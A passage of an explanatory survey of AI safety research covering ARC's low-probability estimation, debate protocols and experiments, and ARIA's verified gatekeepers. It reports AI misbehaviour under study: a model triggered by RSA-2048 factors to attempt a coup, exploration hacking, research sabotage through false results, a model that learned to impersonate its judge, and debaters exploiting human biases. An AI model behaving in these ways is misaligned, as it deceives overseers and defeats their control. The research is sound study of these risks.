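Random networks do nothing useful, so estimating how often they fail catastrophically has no practical value in itself. ARC compares its result to part of the "base case" in a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The "inductive step" would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training. ARC explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, which the present method would ignore, so the explanation would have to specify which ones to track. In November 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, but it had not fully solved even that case.

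In one test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

Real inputs are another problem, because they do not come from a known bell curve. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique by a former ARC researcher now at the European AI Office, imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three occur together about once in 125 billion prompts if the properties are independent, but once in 5,000 if they always coincide. The true rate depends on how people write, and the network's weights may not contain that information.

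Winer's answer is that ARC is willing to learn about the world's data from samples, but will not generalise from samples of the model's behaviour. Training has optimised the model to look good to people and might have taught it to deceive them, whereas nothing has optimised the data in that way. Estimates of how often a real model will fail would then be only as good as ARC's understanding of the model's users.

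ARC also needs a precise definition of good or catastrophic behaviour, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda. One candidate is a detector made of AI models, but a more capable model might fool it. ARC once hoped to address this by checking whether an output looks good for the usual reasons. Winer writes that nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

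Finally, nothing guarantees that any particular estimate is right. Wu and colleagues' theorem limits the average error over random weights, so the estimate for one network could be far off without any sign of it. People could check the estimate by sampling if the event were common, but ARC wants the method for events too rare for that.

The estimator also has to use its explanation without verifying it. ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator could verify, but does not expect this to be feasible because it would multiply the running time by the number of parameters in the network. For a model with a billion parameters, an estimate that otherwise takes one second would take about 32 years.

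### Why ARC wants to watch training

ARC plans to build the explanation while the network trains, because it may be too hard to find one from the finished weights. Winer's argument comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated, meaning its code can be scrambled so that people can still run it but can't feasibly work out how the original worked. In the worst case, a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, and studying them would be hopeless.

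Someone who had watched the program being written would not face this problem. ARC therefore wants a second process to run alongside training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. In ARC's example, a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The finished network might contain no short proof of how unusual it is, but a process that watched the search could record how the network was selected.

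ARC conjectures that the explanation can be found with at most a constant multiple of the computation used for training. If finding it took as much computation as training, the total would double, which ARC calls "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The former ARC researcher sees a practical obstacle if a company builds its new models by continuing to train an old one. ARC will have missed the early training, and the company might have to start again from scratch.

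A model could also misbehave only after a signal that no test will contain. In an example of Christiano's that the critique uses, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and then attempts a coup. Any distribution that testers write down will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of a coup would be too small to affect training. For triggers this hard to find, Hilton suggests that testers might describe the inputs indirectly, for example as all inputs that a hash function (a calculation that is quick to do but hard to reverse) turns into a long string of zeros. According to the critique, ARC accepts that it needs a more sophisticated method but has not proposed one.

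### Can anyone find the explanations?

The same critic's biggest doubt is whether ARC can find explanations at all. One example is estimating how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words, to write at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you". The critic considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because a story could reach that ending in so many ways.

The critic also asked in 2025 where an explanation should stop. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the network gives a deeper reason. But if an explanation may treat such patterns as basic facts, it might also treat "the model behaves well when asked" as one, and miss a model that is only pretending to behave well. Requiring deeper explanations creates a different problem. A network may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding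 a theory of gravity. A search for the best explanation could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network responsible for planning deception.

By 2026, ARC had changed its position and now aims to explain everything a network computes, accepting basic facts only about the data and preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would not accept it as a fact about the data. ARC also no longer expects to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about the network. The estimator would use more computation to work out unimportant details.

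This reply makes the stopping rule clearer but, as ARC acknowledges, it also makes the task harder. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with chess. If the general conjecture is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategy, without having them play. No existing method comes close to doing this.

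Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, mainly because he wants an alternative ready in case current safety methods fail. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that these methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He expects that by then people will be too busy with immediate threats to develop a new approach from scratch.

He describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, while the former researcher puts it near zero. Christiano estimates that the next few years of work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also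 thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

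## Debate between AI systems with a human judge

Debate keeps a person as the judge, unlike ARC's approach, which gives up human understanding to explain everything a network does. The judge reads only a small part of the argument. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and try to expose flaws in each other's case, and the judge decides which is right. Developers reward the winner during training, so if the rules always let an honest debater win, training should push both systems towards honesty. Any guarantee is therefore about the rules of the debate and doesn't explain how the networks work.

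### Splitting a calculation in half

Suppose one system, the proposer, adds up 1,024 entries in a company's accounts and gives the total as £50,100, when the correct total is £50,000. A judge who has time to check only one line can still catch the error with the help of a second system, the critic.

The proposer must first state the running total after entry 512, which should be £26,000. If it gives that figure, the second half must contain an error, and if it gives £26,100, the first half must contain one. Whatever figure it gives, at least one half is wrong, and the critic picks a wrong half. The proposer then states the running total in the middle of that half, and the process repeats. After ten rounds a single line is left, such as £31,250 + £40 = £31,390, and the judge can see that it is wrong. A million entries would take only 20 rounds.

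An honest proposer wins whichever half the critic picks, because every line of a correct calculation is correct. An honest critic also wins against a false total, but it has to do the whole calculation itself to know which half is wrong.

### What the honest side has to compute

The 2018 proposal assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a similar result for honest debaters with realistic limits. Their theorem covers calculations in which some steps depend on human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. If the calculation has T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, not much more than doing the calculation once. A person answers a fixed number of questions, however large T is. The honest debater wins against any opponent,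 even one with unlimited computing power.

Halving works well for accounts because the state of the calculation at any point is a single number. In other tasks the state might be a whole draft contract, which someone would have to read in every round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this with cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question fresh copies of a debater that have not seen the debate. The proposer writes out the whole calculation, the critic names one faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step.

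People often disagree, so the researchers also proved a version of the result for uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the proposer leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes the prediction, raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time under these rules, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

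The number of human judgements in this version is proportional to K², where K measures how much small errors can add up. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. For a delicate calculation, K can be as large as T, which removes the reduction in human judgements. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol would require raters to judge the disputed step about 20 million times, though a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem shows that, for a fixed K, the number of judgements does not grow with the length of the calculation, but it does not show that the number is small enough to be practical.

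The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. It treats human judgement as correct by definition.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge needs to read only about log n bits to settle a question with n bits of input. This holds for roughly the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

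*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that a theory of debate should focus on learning, and that such results address the wrong problem. Even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. Its advantage over people is more likely to come from facts it has learned and they haven't.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest proposer can exploit real debaters' limited computing power by making an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Such arguments appeared in early debate experiments with people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

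Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and the proposer claims that the number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it has factors, but nobody knows a quick way to find them. The proposer divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, so it is likely to challenge a true one and lose. The earlier theorem doesn't help, because an honest critic would have to search through all possible factors.

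In prover-estimator debate, the critic estimates the probability that each subclaim is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The proposer then picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. At each stage, the proposer gains only if it is right about the direction of the critic's error, and it gains little if that error is small.

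Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will probably pick a true one, for which the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the critic's error shrinks to about 0.01. The proposer therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

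This rule makes things harder for honest proposers, because a dishonest critic can cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong.

For example, suppose a drug is judged to work if most studies favour it, and two-thirds do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing. That limit holds even if the studies share a flaw, the kind of case that worries Bowkis and colleagues, but someone still has to justify the 5%. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each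 step could be enough to invalidate it.

Stability affects usefulness more than safety. If a true argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it, but an honest critic can still defeat unstable false arguments on average over many questions. The verdict on any one question may be wrong. The critic may also need far more computation than the proposer. With q subclaims per round, the bound on the critic's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

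An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The researchers published a corrected version in July 2026.

### Rejecting arguments that are too delicate

A newer protocol gives a guarantee for each question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the critic reject any argument whose conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims. If the argument passes this check, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, without having to identify which subclaims are false.

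Suppose the proposer claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 claims must be wrong, so a critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the proposer instead claims that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single mistake could reverse the result, and the critic can reject the argument as too sensitive.

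A real debate may have several levels, because the proposer may need to split the claim about one paper into further claims. With ρ = 4 and d levels, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4^d. For three levels that is 1/64, so about 300 debates would catch the proposer at least once with 99% probability. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so this would take about 300 judgements, compared with 99³, or about 970,000, to check every claim.

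Honesty is the best strategy for both sides under these rules, whatever the other side does. However, an honest proposer must be able to answer every subclaim correctly and find a stable enough argument. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can use substantially fewer than ρ^d judgements if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Checking long chains of reasoning in which every step matters will therefore still require many human judgements. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for computer-checked proofs instead.

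### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The main danger they consider is that it might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Their plan has four steps:

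1. Choose a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad actions cannot do much damage. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre.
2. Train the agent through debate until neither side can do noticeably better by changing its strategy.
3. Obtain evidence that the agent did not hold back during training.
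4. Continue debate training while the agent is in use. A version of the agent trained as a checker also debates each paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

Debate training is meant to limit how often the agent gives wrong answers, not to eliminate them. If the agent takes 2,000 actions before each reset and 0.5% of them are bad, Buhl and colleagues assume that those ten or so are the most damaging actions available. Their argument works only if successful sabotage would take more bad actions than that, so it fails in a high-stakes setting, where one might be enough.

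The evidence for the other assumptions varies widely:

| Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the honest strategy | Proved for stable arguments, if the proposer can answer every subclaim |
| Playing well leads to correct answers | Proved under the same conditions, if human judgements are correct |
| Training has stopped producing improvements | Developers can measure this |
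| Judges make few systematic errors | Developers can measure this where they know the right answers |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low during use | Developers can check that training works as planned, but the argument needs the other assumptions |
| Real research questions have stable arguments | Buhl and colleagues left the evidence blank |
| The agent did not hold back during training | No reliable test yet |

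The last assumption concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test is to keep training the critic against a fixed proposer. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the critic probably had no strong counterarguments left to discover. Buhl and colleagues do not consider any existing test reliable.

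Li and colleagues' protocol makes stability easier to check, because the critic calculates how sensitive each argument is. But the calculation needs an explicit rule for combining the subclaims, such as a majority vote. Nobody has shown that arguments about AI research usually have such a rule. Experienced researchers may also know that an idea is promising without being able to break their reasons into steps.

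Another risk is that a dishonest proposer could use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, which a judge who saw only one subclaim would not notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which can expose this kind of inconsistency. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

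Another approach trains a model to write solutions that a weaker system can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a game in which a "prover" writes solutions and a "verifier" estimates whether they are correct. The prover sometimes plays a helpful role and sometimes a "sneaky" one, in which it tries to make the verifier accept a wrong answer. The aim is a helpful prover that is correct and convincing, and a verifier that no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool. This family is a much smaller set of opponents than the debate theorems cover.

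Training for checkability also made the models less accurate than training for correct answers alone, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding it with two models. Developers first train one to find correct answers, then train the other to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answers. A person would then read an explanation written after the answer was fixed, and that explanation might not show how the first model found the answer.

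### Debate with AI judges

In early experiments, debate often helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it was less reliable when everyone had the same information. The three experiments described next do not test the theorems directly, because their judges read a whole short debate instead of one disputed step.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with a version in which only the proposer defends its answer. They tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge, using programming problems and visual puzzles with known solutions. They scored the judges by giving equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. Debate improved these scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two.

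Debate helped in three of the five pairings of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

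Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its answers contained passages in which it pretended to be the judge.

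With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model largely kept its accuracy. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. The model took more training steps to reach its peak with debate.

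The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. It still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but it improved only slowly. The theorems assume that an honest debater can win in front of the judge, and this result suggests that this may not be true of an actual AI judge.

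### Debate with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

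The title overstates these results. The percentages imply groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for the single adviser. With groups that small, the final scores do not clearly show that debate beat the adviser, or that its readers did better than guessing. The debate group also began below 50%, so some of its improvement could have come from people abandoning a wrong belief and guessing. Combining several people's answers, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

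Results varied more among AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Human judges have systematic weaknesses, which the safety case would need to bound. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested debates in which one side exploited a known bias in human reasoning. Of the 188 judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, 63% sided with that debater. Only two of the eight who did look for inconsistencies sided with it, but eight people are too few to show that looking for them protects judges. Recognising the manipulation didn't seem to help, since eight of the 13 judges whose written explanations alluded to a bias still chose the debater who was using it.

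## Verified gatekeepers around an untrusted AI

Debate leaves the final decision to a person, whom a clever argument can mislead. A gatekeeper leaves it to a program that checks mathematical proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system's output should take effect only if it comes with a proof that it is safe or a proven limit on the risk. The AI itself can be powerful and impossible to understand, because the guarantee comes from three parts outside it:

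- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification.

The certificates for classifiers needed no world model because they only related a network's inputs to its outputs. But whether an action injures someone depends on what happens after the AI acts.

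### From a program to its certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from self-driving cars to stabilising the climate. One of the simplest is translating software from C into Rust. The specification is that the Rust program behaves like the C program and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do.

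Suppose a C program finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, rounded down, by calculating (a + b)/2. The world model says that both numbers are between 0 and one billion, and that a is never greater than b. A language model proposes a + (b − a)/2 as the Rust version and supplies a proof:

1. a + b equals 2a + (b − a).
2. Halving 2a leaves no remainder, so rounding affects only the half of b − a. Both programs therefore give the same answer.
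3. No step produces a number above two billion, so every result fits in the 32 bits that the computer reserves for it.

The verifier checks each step and accepts the translation. If the language model had proposed a + (b − a + 1)/2, it could not have supplied a valid proof, because when a = 0 and b = 1 the original gives 0 and this translation gives 1.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the program receives a = 3 and b = 0, the C version gives 1 and the Rust version gives 2, because both languages round −1.5 to −1. The proof is still valid, but only under the assumption that this input never occurs.

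### Grades for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measured assurance |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | People's intuitive judgements | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI-generated causal models, tested against human ones | Plain language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
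| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic that uses neural networks to define some concepts | Automated attacks |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that use the AI's internal states |
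| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The methods of grades 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Grade 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Grade 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

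They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least grade 8. Anthropic's filters against weapons requests would get only grade 2 for their specification, because a neural network learns the plain-language rules from examples.

People need to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI or the proof, so grade 9 is enough for a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect.

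### Checking is easier than finding

The main attraction of a gatekeeper is that an AI can do the hard work without anyone having to trust it. Suppose an AI designs a controller to keep an electricity grid close to 50 hertz. Every second the controller halves any deviation, and then changes in demand move the frequency by up to 0.1 hertz. The AI offers the range from 49.8 to 50.2 hertz as its certificate.

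If the frequency starts anywhere in that range, the controller cuts the deviation to at most 0.1 hertz and demand adds at most another 0.1, so the frequency is still in the range a second later. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so this short calculation covers all future patterns of demand within the limit.

An AI may need an enormous search to find a suitable certificate for a realistic controller, but checking the certificate can still be quick. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the certificate fails the check. *Safeguarded AI* (2026) states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". It is a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is funding work on these ideas.

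A gatekeeper can also check one plan at a time, which is much easier than proving that a large network will never produce a dangerous plan. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a readable model of the world may be easier to build than a readable AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

This argument covers the plan and the proof, but not the world model or the specification, which the main objections are about.

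### Modelling the world

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in its model of the world, which critics may say is too complicated to model accurately. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe in the model for 100 steps has at least a 90% chance of being safe in reality. For 1,000 steps that minimum drops to 37%, so the argument works best for short tasks.

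Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan only if it could predict the results, so accurate world models must be possible. But the gatekeeper's model has to cover every plan the AI might propose, while the AI has to predict the results of only one. People also have to be able to audit the gatekeeper's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

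Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. An explicit assumption may still be false, but people can challenge it. A monitor can also compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system if the two differ, provided the difference appears before the damage is done.

### When caution blocks useful actions

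Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour by listing what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier would then accept a plan only if it was safe in every listed case. Such a model is easier to read, but it can make the verifier reject useful actions. For example, if any pedestrian might jump into the road at any moment, the verifier could never accept a plan to drive past one.

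Uncertainty about numbers has the same effect. If the grid's engineers allowed for changes in demand of up to 0.3 hertz instead of 0.1, the narrowest range they could certify would extend 0.6 hertz either side of 50. The controller would then fail a specification that allowed a deviation of only 0.5 hertz, even if real changes never exceeded 0.1.

Dalrymple and colleagues would limit this problem by using precise models where possible, such as for sensors, and looser ones for people. They also suggest certifying the AI for a limited period, after which it must pass again or hand over to a safe mode. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, adds a backup controller that performs less well but is safe in more situations, and that takes over whenever the verifier can't approve the main one. These measures make caution less restrictive, but how much useful work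 the AI can still do depends on the task.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to decide what to prove, and a precise specification can still leave out something important. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

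Gaps are much harder to find in a rule such as "never give harmful advice". Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. Developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

Dalrymple's plan for ARIA gives an example of a formal rule about harm. The rule limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. Once someone has defined "injured", the rule is precise. But an AI that does nothing always satisfies it, even if someone is drowning in front of it. A proof can't settle whether failing to rescue someone counts as harm, because that is a moral question.

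Another option is to replace harm with something measurable, such as the number of complaints. Complaints may rise and fall with harm in ordinary use, but a capable AI may find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The specification has to be more accurate for a more capable AI.

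Developers could also train a system to infer the specification from people's choices. But several goals can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. The inferred specification is also usually another network that people can't read, which brings back Christiano's problem of having to trust the first model of the overseer.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for. That is fair, but a gatekeeper depends on the statement more, because it lets through anything that satisfies the statement. Their more useful suggestion is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. For example, engineers can formally define a collision even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

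They also suggest starting with narrow properties, for example by proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. This is more practical than defining harm in general, though biologists would still have to decide which sequences are dangerous. AI systems could help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts give different results.

### ARIA's £59 million programme

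ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a working gatekeeper. Under Dalrymple's original plan, advanced AI models would help human experts write world models and specifications, and would search for proofs that a formally verified program would check. A training process would then turn a general-purpose model into a controller that was easier to verify.

The programme aimed to show that a system with guarantees could outperform existing methods in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In a simple model of their incentives, cooperation could become rational if the research took less than 15 years and the guarded systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

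ARIA (2025) planned to pay up to five teams a total of £1 million to develop proposals for the machine-learning work, then give one winner £18 million. It cancelled that award before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to its work on tools for modelling and proof.

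ARIA also dropped the second phase of its projects on physical systems. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this had turned out to be wrong. The assumption mattered because a gatekeeper offers no protection against an AI that someone else runs without one.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new strategy in May 2026. In a thesis also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity.

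None of these reasons is evidence that gatekeepers don't work. But the machine-learning strand was supposed to show, at least in simulation, that a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones. ARIA cancelled it before anyone could find out whether that was true, so the objection about excessive caution still lacks the promised practical answer.

The first phase of the applications work has produced more preparation than results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA chose nine teams. For one project in this area, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. They are now working with companies to build and test tools, but ARIA's account of the project includes no measured gains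 in safety or performance.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

Software is a good place to start because its behaviour is easier to specify than harm in the outside world. An attacker who can only send data to a computer can succeed only by making its code do something the designers did not intend. If engineers specify everything the code is allowed to do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has nothing to exploit.

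HACMS, a US military research programme, set a precedent by using formal proofs to protect vehicle control software, including a helicopter's. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But proofs about code do not stop attackers from tricking employees, tampering with suppliers or exploiting the physical behaviour of a chip. ARIA cites estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

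ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software for containing AI agents and code used on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. In his original plan, Dalrymple had criticised this kind of testing for giving little assurance about anything the testers did not try. ARIA now uses it to look for mistakes that the proofs can't reveal, such as incomplete specifications and false assumptions.

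### From years to days

Until recently, formal proofs took so much expert work that they were impractical for most developers. According to ARIA's call for proposals, verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is about one and a half lines per person per working day. CompCert, a verified program for translating C into machine code, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

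AI had begun to reduce this work by 2025. Bursuc and colleagues tested existing language models on a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, which ARIA cites. The models could write a program and prove it correct for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of those in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use.

Much larger proofs followed in 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company had published in September. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs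 to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, finished the computer-checked version in 24 days, and that the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

These projects are not directly comparable with seL4, because mathematicians had already proved both theorems, while engineers need new proofs when they write or change software. Running the agents also costs money. But the main obstacle used to be the shortage of experts who could spend years on a proof, and AI has made that shortage much less important.

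### When people disagree about what to prove

Mathematicians agreed in advance on what the two proofs had to establish. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The classification is harder to state because it describes several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. If the agents had defined any of these groups wrongly, they could have proved a different theorem. Experts can check the agents' definitions against the published ones, but an overseer has no agreed definition of "safe" to check against.

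Faster proofs make it easier to improve a specification. Engineers can write several versions, ask an AI for a proof or a counterexample for each, and study the cases where the versions disagree. In the sorting example, an AI might quickly produce the program that returns an empty list. Someone still has to notice that users didn't want this, which is harder when the output is a long medical plan or an economic policy.

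Faster proofs do not settle disagreements about values. Suppose two groups disagree about how much risk a self-driving car may impose on pedestrians to protect its passengers. Engineers might prove that a car follows either group's rule, but the proof can't show which rule is right. A written specification at least lets the public and regulators see the choice and object to it. ARIA is also funding research on how people with different interests could agree on acceptable risks.

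An AI can draft a missing specification, but people then have to trust the AI again unless they can check the draft. A proof checker rejects false proofs but accepts a correct proof of a badly chosen rule. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs, and the programme is developing tools to help people audit both. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

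## What theorems say cannot be certified

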